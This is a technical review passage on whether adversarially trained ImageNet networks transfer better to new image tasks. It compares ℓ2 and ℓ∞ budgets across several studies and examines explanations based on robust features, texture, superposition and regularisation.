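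At larger budgets, the ℓ2 networks were ahead. The best ℓ2 result for frozen features on CIFAR-100 was 79.43%, two points above the best ℓ∞ result. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 baseline was also two points better in the ℓ2 experiments (57.94% compared with 55.57%), although it was presumably the same network in both. Something in the transfer step must have differed, even if only the random seed. ResNet-18 gives a slightly cleaner comparison because its two baselines were only 0.7 points apart. Its best ℓ2 result on CIFAR-100 was 1.7 points above its best ℓ∞ result, so ℓ2 may have an advantage of about a point.

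CIFAR may tolerate such large budgets because enlarging its small photographs moves the classes further apart, or because an ordinary ImageNet network's features work badly on blurred photographs. The ℓ∞ results fit the second explanation better. Enlarging a photograph increases the ℓ2 distance between classes but not the ℓ∞ distance, because copying a pixel doesn't change the largest difference at any one pixel. If enlargement helped only by moving the classes further apart, it should help much less under ℓ∞. Yet CIFAR-100 did best at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which matches an ℓ2 budget of about 2.7, close to its best ℓ2 budget of 3. An ℓ∞ sweep on sharp photographs would be a better test.

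### Four source networks and 14,400 copies

The largest comparison of norms on target tasks comes from Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They downloaded four ImageNet ResNet-50s: an ordinary one, one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and two trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They then fine-tuned 14,400 copies on ordinary images, varying three things besides the source network:

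- The target task was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, SVHN (house numbers photographed in the street), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) or KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).
- They retrained the final layer together with the last zero, one, three or nine blocks of the network, where each block has three convolutional layers.
- They used between 100 target images and the whole training set, with up to 20 random subsets for each of the smaller sizes.

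Retraining one or three blocks generally worked best. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent after retraining three blocks on 1,600 images. The bottom row gives the source networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Target task | Ordinary | ℓ2, 3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.74 | 83.76 | 83.47 | 81.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.88 | 45.64 | 44.49 | 40.82 |
| SVHN | 62.14 | 77.84 | 75.24 | 76.77 |
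| Fashion-MNIST | 85.39 | 87.58 | 87.09 | 86.91 |
| KMNIST | 74.06 | 84.95 | 83.66 | 85.52 |
| MNIST | 94.47 | 97.13 | 97.00 | 97.16 |
| ImageNet (source) | 76.13 | 57.90 | 62.42 | 47.91 |

All three adversarial networks beat the ordinary one on every task. Across six tasks and ten amounts of data, the ℓ2 network came first in 48 of 60 comparisons, and Utrera and colleagues conclude that the ℓ2 constraint is best. But the ℓ2 network's lead over the better ℓ∞ network was usually small. With 1,600 images, that lead was never much more than one point, while its lead over the ordinary network ranged from two points to almost 16.

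Three adversarial networks are too few to separate the effect of the norm from that of the budget's strength. The ℓ2 network's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the two ℓ∞ networks, which suggests that it is about as strongly constrained as an ℓ∞ network with a budget of 5/255. If transfer accuracy peaks near that strength, the ℓ2 network would transfer best whatever its norm. But it beat both ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR, where the weaker ℓ∞ budget did better, and on SVHN, where the stronger one did. This is some evidence against the budget explanation, because both tasks would have to peak, by coincidence, near the same untested budget.

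Each setting is represented by a single source network. The thousands of fine-tuned copies show how much results vary with the target images and the random seed, but not how much they would vary if someone retrained the ImageNet networks. A lead of one point could easily come from a lucky training run. Isolating the effect of the norm would require several source networks at each of many budgets in both norms.

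### How much target data there is

The amount of target data mattered far more than the norm. The next table gives the ℓ2 network's lead over the ordinary one, in points, for different numbers of target images.

| Target task | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +14.4 | +24.7 | +15.7 | +7.8 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| KMNIST | +17.5 | +19.2 | +10.9 | +6.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
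| MNIST | +15.1 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.7 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | +3.4 | +4.8 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +7.8 | +3.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

On SVHN, the adversarial network was as accurate with 400 images as the ordinary one with 1,600 (both about 62%). Its lead nearly disappeared with the whole training set. The figures in the last column come from one run each, so their exact values are unreliable.

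The gain isn't always largest with the fewest images. With a hundred images, CIFAR-100 has one example per class, and every network scored below 9%. The adversarial features can't help much until there are enough examples to train a useful classifier on those features. With plenty of examples, the retrained blocks can learn whatever the ordinary features lack.

Deng and colleagues' theory doesn't predict this pattern. In their bound, the error from having few target examples is the same for both kinds of training, so the advantage of better features shouldn't shrink as target data grow. But their theory covers frozen features, and here three blocks could change.

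More target data can also turn a gain into a loss if the source budget was too large. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ network with a budget of 8/255 led the ordinary network by 1.4 points with 1,600 images, but trailed it by 0.8 points with the full 50,000. On CIFAR-100, it fell from three points ahead to more than two behind. The ℓ2 network stayed ahead on both datasets.

The choice of norm can be irrelevant when the target dataset is large enough to train a network from scratch. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on all the target task's training images beat every transferred network on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST.

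### An ℓ∞ network that transferred worse

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, got the opposite result from Salman and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, froze it and fitted a new final layer to ordinary CIFAR images. The resulting model was less accurate on both CIFAR tasks than one built on a normally trained ResNet-50.

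Utrera and colleagues respond that their own network, trained with an ℓ2 constraint, did transfer better. Their results don't support the suggestion that the norm made the difference, because their ℓ∞ network with a budget of 4/255 also beat the ordinary one on CIFAR, for every amount of data. So did Salman and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks, which they tested with frozen features as Shafahi and colleagues did.

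The ordinary networks differ much more. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) give an independent figure for a frozen ordinary ResNet-50. They fitted the final layer by logistic regression and tried 45 strengths of weight penalty for each task. The table compares the three sets of results, in per cent.

| Frozen ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ |
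|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, 5/255 | 90.49 | 88.33 | 72.84 | 68.88 |
| Salman and colleagues, 4/255 | 78.16 | 93.35 | 55.57 | 77.17 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 91.8 | – | 76.0 | – |

Salman and colleagues' ordinary network scores 12 to 14 points below the other two on CIFAR-10 and 17 to 20 points below them on CIFAR-100. The cause could be how they fitted the final layer, using random crops of the tiny images and a fixed weight penalty, or it could be the source network itself. Kornblith and colleagues found that frozen features are very sensitive to how the ImageNet network was trained. Among networks they trained with one recipe, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99, but among publicly available networks trained with various recipes it was only 0.37.

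A weak baseline can't be the whole explanation, because Shafahi and colleagues' adversarial network was also five points worse than Salman and colleagues' on CIFAR-10 and eight points worse on CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues used free adversarial training, which reduces computation by updating the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass. Their network's ImageNet accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 63.9% for Salman and colleagues'. Part of that difference comes from the slightly larger budget. The simple final layer wasn't limiting accuracy, because when Shafahi and colleagues added a hidden layer, the classifier fitted every CIFAR-100 training image but was no better on new ones.

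Salman and colleagues' best ℓ∞ networks would beat Kornblith and colleagues' baseline by about two points on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, while the best ℓ2 networks would beat it by about three points on each. These leads are small enough that a somewhat worse adversarial network could easily score below the baseline.

Shafahi and colleagues also transferred networks between the two CIFAR datasets, neither of which needed its photographs enlarged. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1% in one direction and from 49.7% to 41.6% in the other. An ordinary CIFAR network is trained on 32-pixel photographs, so it lacks the disadvantage that an ordinary ImageNet network seems to have on them. But the budget was severe for networks of this kind, and had already lowered the CIFAR-100 source network's accuracy on its own task by 19 points.

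### Is CIFAR's best budget large or small?

Utrera and colleagues advise a smaller budget for CIFAR than for their other target tasks, whereas Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR needed a larger budget than most of theirs. Both findings can be true because the two papers compared CIFAR with very different tasks. Utrera and colleagues used digits, characters and clothes, while Salman and colleagues used mainly sharp photographs of subjects such as pets, flowers and food, for which ResNet-50's best ℓ2 budget was never above 1.

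The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets agree well. Utrera and colleagues base their advice on comparing ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and the smaller is about as strong as the ℓ2 budget that worked best for CIFAR in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

Utrera and colleagues attribute their pattern to how similar each target dataset is to ImageNet. CIFAR, like ImageNet, shows animals and vehicles, and they suggest that a large perturbation destroys low-level features that help tell these apart. Those features are less useful for house numbers and Japanese characters. Images in all six of their target datasets are only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so resolution can't explain the difference between them. But resolution clearly matters too, since Salman and colleagues raised the best budget for Pets just by shrinking the photographs. The best budget therefore probably depends on both the content and the resolution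 of the target images.

There is little evidence for the content effect. With 1,600 images, the larger ℓ∞ budget was better by 1.5 points on SVHN and 1.9 on KMNIST, but the two budgets were within 0.2 points of each other on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are no closer to ImageNet than SVHN or KMNIST.

### Other kinds of perturbation

Newer research hasn't settled which norm is better for transfer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained architectures and six target datasets, but it studies adversarial training on the target task and measures the resulting robustness. It finds that ordinary convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets are often the best starting point, even when the goal is robustness.

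Most work on robustness now uses ℓ∞. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) calls it the most widely studied norm, and treats 4/255 as a moderate budget and 8/255 as a high one. Both are probably too large for transfer to sharp photographs, since they match ℓ2 budgets well above 1. A standard ℓ∞ network that transfers badly may simply have been trained with too large a budget.

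A norm is only one way to limit a perturbation. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, elastic distortions and attacks based on JPEG compression. Robustness to one type sometimes didn't carry over to another, so the type of perturbation affects what a network learns to ignore. The paper didn't test the networks on new tasks. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this for networks trained with noise, rotations and shifts, mainly to separate the effects of regularisation from those of robustness.

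Utrera and colleagues also varied how they chose the perturbation while keeping its ℓ2 limit at 3. Training with 20 PGD steps gave slightly better transfer than training with one. Random noise helped less than either, but still beat ordinary training on all six tasks. In the linear theory, random noise of that length should have almost no effect. They trained the noise network themselves but had downloaded the ordinarily trained one, so a difference in training may have contributed to the gain.

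They suggest limiting the perturbation's frequencies instead of its pixel values. This would be a natural test of Deng and colleagues' theory of ℓ∞ training, because the theory assumes a sparse signal, and a photograph's frequencies fit that assumption better than its pixels do.

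## What adversarially trained features respond to

Networks trained adversarially on ImageNet rely less on fine texture than ordinary networks, and people can recognise more of what their features represent. Several researchers think this is why these networks transfer well. A preference for shape can't be the whole explanation, though, because adversarially trained networks often transfer worse to sharp photographs, and networks trained directly to ignore texture don't transfer as well as they do.

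### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has changed every image, within the budget, to make the feature as misleading as possible:

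$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big],\qquad \text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive value for the first quantity and a negative value for the second.

For a linear feature with weights u, robust usefulness is usefulness minus ε‖u‖\*. Suppose two features have a usefulness of 0.5, but the dual norms of their weights are 0.2 and 3. A feature that picks up a faint pattern needs large weights to reach a variance of one. At ε = 1, their robust usefulness values are 0.3 and −2.5, so only the first feature is robust. At ε = 0.1, the values are 0.48 and 0.2, so both features are robust.

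Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The small perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

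Some adversarial examples instead exploit a blind spot in one network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues also allow for this possibility.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) describe adversarial training as a prior, a preference built into training for some features over others. They compare it with the design of convolutional networks, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. They argue that a network that has to ignore small perturbations, which people hardly notice, should learn features more like the ones people use.

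Adversarial training makes the network give up useful non-robust features, which explains why source accuracy falls but not why transfer improves. Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust features depend less on the peculiarities of the source dataset. That may be right, but Ilyas and colleagues took their training and test images from the same dataset, so their experiment can't show whether non-robust features are less useful on other datasets.

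### Reconstructing images from representations

Engstrom and colleagues tested the idea by trying to recover a photograph from its representation R. They took a target photograph x₂ and an unrelated starting photograph x₁, then adjusted the pixels of x₁ by gradient descent to bring the two representations together:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting image often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the image resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. The method also worked when the starting image was random noise, and when the target showed a kind of object absent from the training data.

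They then limited how far the pixels could move. The adversarially trained network's representation stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the training budget, so adversarial training had changed the network's behaviour even on perturbations well above the size it was trained on.

A second probe adjusted an image to make one number in its representation as large as possible. In the adversarially trained network, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and increasing the same number produced the same pattern from different starting images. In the ordinary network, the results mostly looked meaningless.

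Transfer doesn't require either property. A new final layer only has to separate ordinary photographs, and it never receives images optimised to imitate another image's representation. A failed reconstruction also doesn't mean that the information is missing. Other researchers have reconstructed images from ordinary networks by training a separate decoder or by favouring natural-looking results. Engstrom and colleagues fairly object that these methods add information that didn't come from the network, but a new final layer also learns from data outside the network.

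Some probe results follow almost directly from the training objective. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a prediction, usually by plotting the input gradient. Adversarially trained networks produce cleaner-looking maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the ℓ1 penalty that an ℓ∞ perturbation budget puts on the gradient, because ℓ1 penalties tend to push many entries to zero. Their proof covers two-layer networks and a method closely related to adversarial training, as the budget approaches zero and with unlimited data. If the same reasoning holds for deep networks, adversarial training would make their maps sparse whether or not their features were useful for a new task.

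### Shape and texture

Stylized ImageNet repaints ImageNet's photographs in the style of various paintings, which replaces their textures but keeps most of their outlines. Utrera and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 57.9 |
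| Stylized ImageNet, no further training | 11.4 | 20.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet, after fine-tuning | 36.1 | 64.2 |

Without further training, the adversarially trained network kept 35% of its ImageNet accuracy on the repainted images, while the ordinary one kept 15%. Its 28-point lead after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because only the final layer was retrained according to the paper's text, but three blocks were according to its table. If only the final layer was retrained, its frozen features must already have described the repainted objects much better than the ordinary network's did, but if three blocks were, it may just have been easier to adapt.

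They also retrained three blocks of each network on two altered versions of Caltech-101. When they shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the adversarially trained network reached 83.7% and the ordinary one 79.1%. When they removed roughly the highest 14% of the spatial frequencies, which carry the finest detail, the figures were 85.3% and 80.7%. Without matching results for the unaltered photographs, we can't tell how much of either 4.6-point lead is due to the alteration. Both alterations blur outlines as well as textures, so these tests are better evidence that the adversarially trained network is robust to a loss of detail than that it relies more on shapes than on textures.

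Salman and colleagues tested the shape explanation more directly. They transferred networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which had learned to ignore texture without adversarial training, to new tasks. These networks did worse than the adversarially trained ones on every dataset tested. So ignoring texture, at least when a network learns it this way, isn't enough to produce the benefit. It might still contribute, since training on stylized images could also harm transfer in other ways and hide the gain.

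This comparison is more informative than the others because it varies the suspected cause. An adversarially trained network differs from an ordinary one in many ways, and a probe measures one of them. A probe can show that a property accompanies better transfer, but not that the property causes it. The cause could equally be another effect of the same training, such as regularisation.

Ignoring texture and resisting attack are also rather different properties. Utrera and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with three PGD steps. At the larger of two small budgets, a network trained on ImageNet scored 34.7%. Training only on the repainted images of Stylized ImageNet lowered the score to 25.5%, while training on both datasets raised it slightly, to 38.5%.

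The transfer results on DTD, whose classes are textures, don't clearly support the shape explanation either. If adversarial training mainly removed texture information, accuracy should drop most on DTD. But with frozen features and an ℓ2 budget of 3, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy on Pets as on DTD, and more on Birdsnap. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because fur and plumage are textures too.

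### Which training images matter

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. The calculation multiplies the gradients of the two images' losses with respect to the weights, after correcting for the curvature H of the training loss:

$$\text{influence}=-\,g_{\text{train}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$$

Two images influence each other strongly when changing the weights to fit one also has a large effect on the loss for the other.

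Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned three blocks of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then found each network's most influential training image for every test image. The two images belonged to the same class 78.6% of the time for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. In their examples, the adversarially trained network's most influential images also tended to look more like the test images. For a blue car, its most influential image was another blue car, while the ordinary network's was a red truck.

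They conclude that adversarially trained networks learn from similar-looking examples, as people do, and that this at least partly explains the better transfer. They point out that the 23.5-point gap is much larger than the accuracy difference of about four points, but there is no reason to expect the two gaps to be the same size. Matching labels are also a poor measure of visual similarity, because any network that groups the classes well should produce many matches. Since they measured influence after fine-tuning, the pattern may be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause.

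### Counting features

Interpretability researchers have recently studied how many features a network represents and how much they overlap. In superposition, a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions, but the features then interfere with one another. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

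In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18s, which had been trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For a given number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, which they can't measure directly in a real network. Whatever its cause, more accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself predict better transfer. Even at a budget of 1, the ResNet-18 transferred to full-size Pets worse than the ordinary one did.

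Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training drops the non-robust features. In a toy problem, a network with 20 hidden units had to reconstruct 100 inputs, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. This is much like the thresholding in Deng and colleagues' linear theory. But the split may be this clean only because the strong inputs were 30 times as large as the weak ones.

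Adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features a network uses, and the direction varies across tasks and layers. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) count "effective features" by how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its entries. Four equally active entries count as four features, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Adversarial training as much as doubled the count on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones, which feed the representation used for transfer.

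How clean a network's features are may also be a poor guide to how it uses them. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with and without perturbations to its word vectors. Both versions chose the right one of two names to complete a sentence more than 99% of the time, and the adversarially trained version used 26% fewer features to do it. Yet to recover 70% of this behaviour, Elimadi had to keep 1,000 internal connections in the adversarially trained version and only 512 in the ordinary one. To recover 95%, the adversarially trained version needed fewer connections, 2,000 compared with 16,000.

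On a second task, completing a span of years with a later year, the adversarially trained version again used fewer features. But its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, so some of the features it lost were evidently useful.

### When a network ignores too much

A network is excessively invariant if it ignores differences that matter for the task. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's activations. Adversarial training can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended ones.

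Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations within the budget that change an image's true class but not the network's answer. For example, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested an MNIST network that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to give the original digit's correct label under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. By editing digits by hand within that limit, they changed people's answers in 88% of cases. The network's label matched people's on only 12% of the edited digits, because the guarantee preserved the original label even when the edit had changed the true class.

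ImageNet budgets are much less extreme. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 19, while the largest budget in the transfer experiments is 5. Those budgets are therefore probably too small to turn one ImageNet object into a very different one.

The perturbations used in adversarial training may be too large for the target task, which can depend on differences that ImageNet's labels don't record. Suppose a perturbation hides a small marking that distinguishes two bird species, and ImageNet puts both species in one class. The source loss then doesn't reward the network for representing the marking, and adversarial training encourages the network to ignore it.

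This would explain why fine-grained tasks might need small budgets, as Salman and colleagues' granularity hypothesis proposes. It also fits their Birdsnap results. Retraining the whole network, which lets it relearn missing details, recovered most of the accuracy lost with frozen features. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't measure which details the network ignored. A more direct test would be to edit such markings in photographs of birds and compare how much the representations of ordinary and adversarially trained networks change.

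## Experiments that separate regularisation from robustness

Xu and colleagues found that several regularisers that involve no adversary can improve transfer while making a network less robust. They argue that regularisation is also the better explanation for the gains from adversarial training. Their experiments are useful because, unlike probes, they change the suspected cause directly. The finding is reasonably well supported for low-resolution target images, but the explanation is less so, partly because their main measure of transfer can improve just from a network getting worse at its source task.

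### Transfer on the data's surface, robustness off it

Their argument starts with a toy example in which images lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, since real images fill only a tiny part of that space. Source and target losses depend only on the model's outputs on the surface. But an attacker can push an image off the surface, so robustness also depends on the outputs elsewhere.

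Suppose each input has two coordinates, the second of which is zero for every real input, and we add K times the second coordinate to the model's output. This changes nothing on real inputs, so the source and target losses don't depend on K. But an attacker who moves the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1K, which we can make as large as we like by raising K. Changing K therefore changes the model's robustness without affecting transfer, so in this sense robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer.

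The proof is valid, but it shows only that one of the two properties can occur without the other in some model. It does not establish that this happens in trained networks. The properties are probably harder to separate there, since Ilyas and colleagues found that some of the patterns attackers use also help to classify ordinary photographs.

### A smaller model and a lower relative loss

In the second half of the example, Xu and colleagues regularise the model by limiting the average size of its outputs to c. The best model is then the true source function, scaled down if needed to meet the limit. They prove that lowering c never increases the relative transfer loss, which is the target loss minus the source loss.

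To see what this does and doesn't guarantee, suppose the correct output is always (10, 0) on the source task and (6, 8) on the target task, and the loss is the distance from the correct output.

| Limit c | Model's output | Source loss | Target loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 0) | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 6 | (6, 0) | 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |

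Lowering c from 10 to 6 reduces the target loss. Below 6, the target loss rises again, but the relative loss keeps falling because the source loss rises faster. A model that outputs zero for every input has the lowest relative loss.

### A bound on the worst case

The general theorem covers a feature extractor f, which computes the representation, and a final layer g, refitted for each task. Let F be the class of feature extractors that a training method can produce. For each of them, fit the best final layer to the source task and the best final layer to the target task, and compare the two losses. The largest gap in the class is

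$$d_{\mathcal F}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\min_{g}\ell_S(g\circ f)-\min_{g}\ell_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

where ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the source and target losses. The trained network's relative transfer loss can't exceed this gap, because its feature extractor is a member of the class. A regulariser that removes members from the class can lower the bound but never raise it.

The actual loss can still move in the opposite direction. Suppose the class has three members, and training picks the one with the lowest source loss.

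| Feature extractor | Source loss | Target loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Training picks network A, while network B sets the bound on relative loss at 0.6. A regulariser that rules out B lowers the bound to 0.2 but doesn't change the trained network. One that rules out A leaves the bound at 0.6, but training then picks B, so the relative loss triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Ruling out both gives the lowest bound, 0.1, but raises the target loss from 0.3 to 0.5.

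Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a low target loss also requires a low source loss, which a strong regulariser may prevent. They prove that the bound is tight only in the sense that, for any source task and any collection of target inputs, some labelling of those inputs makes the relative loss equal to the bound. There is no particular reason to think that CIFAR-10 or any other real dataset has such labels.

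The network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input value, connects the theorem with adversarial training. Penalising the worst change that a perturbation can cause in the network's output is exactly equivalent to penalising its Jacobian, but only while the perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off. The paper then defines a feature extractor as usable if, with the penalty included, it does at least as well as a model that always outputs zero. It proves that a stronger Jacobian penalty leaves a strictly smaller class of usable feature extractors.

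This link also makes regularisation and robustness less distinct. When a network has a small Jacobian, small changes to its input change its output only slightly, which is nearly the definition of robustness to small perturbations. In this part of the theory, adversarial training regularises the network by making it locally robust.

### Regularising without an adversary

Xu and colleagues trained some ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and transferred them to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They trained others on ImageNet and transferred them to CIFAR-10, which they chose because Salman and colleagues had found the closest link between robustness and transfer there. They used fixed-feature transfer throughout and measured robustness on the source task, as accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.25.

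They varied one source of regularisation at a time:

- They changed the norm of the source network's final layer, either with a penalty or by fixing the norm at a chosen value. Their reasoning is that a large final layer lets the features stay small, so a larger norm in the final layer means stronger regularisation of the feature extractor.
- They penalised the feature extractor's Jacobian.
- They applied weight decay of various strengths to the feature extractor.
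- They added Gaussian noise to the training images, or stored each pixel value with fewer than eight bits.
- They blurred the ImageNet photographs, or shrank them and enlarged them again.
- They rotated or shifted some of the training images by a fixed amount. They expected these two changes not to act as regularisers.

The table shows what happened as each change became stronger. Relative transfer here is target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for an ordinary network.

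| Change | Relative transfer | Robust accuracy on the source task |
|---|---|---|
| Larger final-layer norm | Rose | Fell |
| Jacobian penalty | Rose | Fell sharply at high strength |
| Weight decay | Rose | Fell sharply at high strength |
| Gaussian noise, fewer bits | Rose | Rose a little, then fell |
| Blurring, shrinking | Rose | Fell |
| Rotation, shifting | No clear trend | No clear trend |

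With the final-layer changes, the correlation between robustness and relative transfer was about −0.9. The trends were similar under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, with a slightly smaller budget. Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They excluded settings where training did not converge.

The theory explains the result for Gaussian noise fairly well. As in linear regression, the first-order effect of the noise averages out. For a ReLU network with a squared loss and small noise of variance σ², what remains is a penalty on the gradient of the output h:

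$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss with noise}\big]\approx \text{loss}+\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_2^2$$

Rotating or shifting images by a fixed amount doesn't average out in this way. Xu and colleagues take the lack of a trend for these changes as support for their theory. But their conditions are only sufficient, so a change that breaks them may still have an effect. Blurring also breaks them, because a blurred photograph doesn't equal the original on average, yet it improved relative transfer.

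Resolution is a simpler explanation for the blurring result, because training on blurred photographs stops a network from relying on fine detail that enlarged CIFAR images lack. Xu and colleagues give much the same reason for trying blurring. If this explanation is right, a network can get part of the CIFAR gain without becoming robust. But resolution can't explain the results for SVHN, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are both 32 pixels wide.

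### Relative and absolute accuracy

Xu and colleagues subtract source accuracy to reduce its influence on the comparison. The full score, with a zero marking the ordinary network, is

$$(\text{target}-\text{source})-(\text{target}_0-\text{source}_0)$$

A network's relative score therefore rises by a point if it loses a point of source accuracy and its target accuracy stays the same. In Salman and colleagues' experiments with frozen ResNet-50s, the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 was 14.2 points less accurate than the ordinary network on Pets and 19.7 points less accurate on ImageNet, so its relative score for Pets is +5.4. Choosing a pet classifier by this score would mean picking the less accurate network. The score is also positive on the other eleven target tasks, although accuracy fell on nine of the twelve.

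The subtraction can also create a negative correlation with robustness. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same task, so it tends to fall when source accuracy falls. For example, three networks could all reach 50% on the target task, with source accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and robust accuracies of 45%, 40% and 35%. Relative to the first network, their transfer scores would be 0, +10 and +20. The correlation between robustness and relative transfer would be −1, even though all three networks have the same target accuracy.

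This probably accounts for some of the pattern with the Jacobian penalty and weight decay, since Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness in both cases to worse performance on the source task. They explain the final-layer result differently, arguing that a large final layer makes the whole classifier more sensitive even though it keeps the features small. The correlation of −0.9 may therefore be partly genuine, but its exact size is hard to interpret without the source accuracies.

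Their appendix repeats the comparison with absolute target accuracy. Most of the regularisers and augmentations could improve on ordinary training, and some did better than adversarial training, but target accuracy no longer rose steadily with their strength. A strong Jacobian penalty, for example, lowered target accuracy because it damaged the network's ordinary performance too much. Adversarial training also raises target accuracy and then lowers it as its budget grows.

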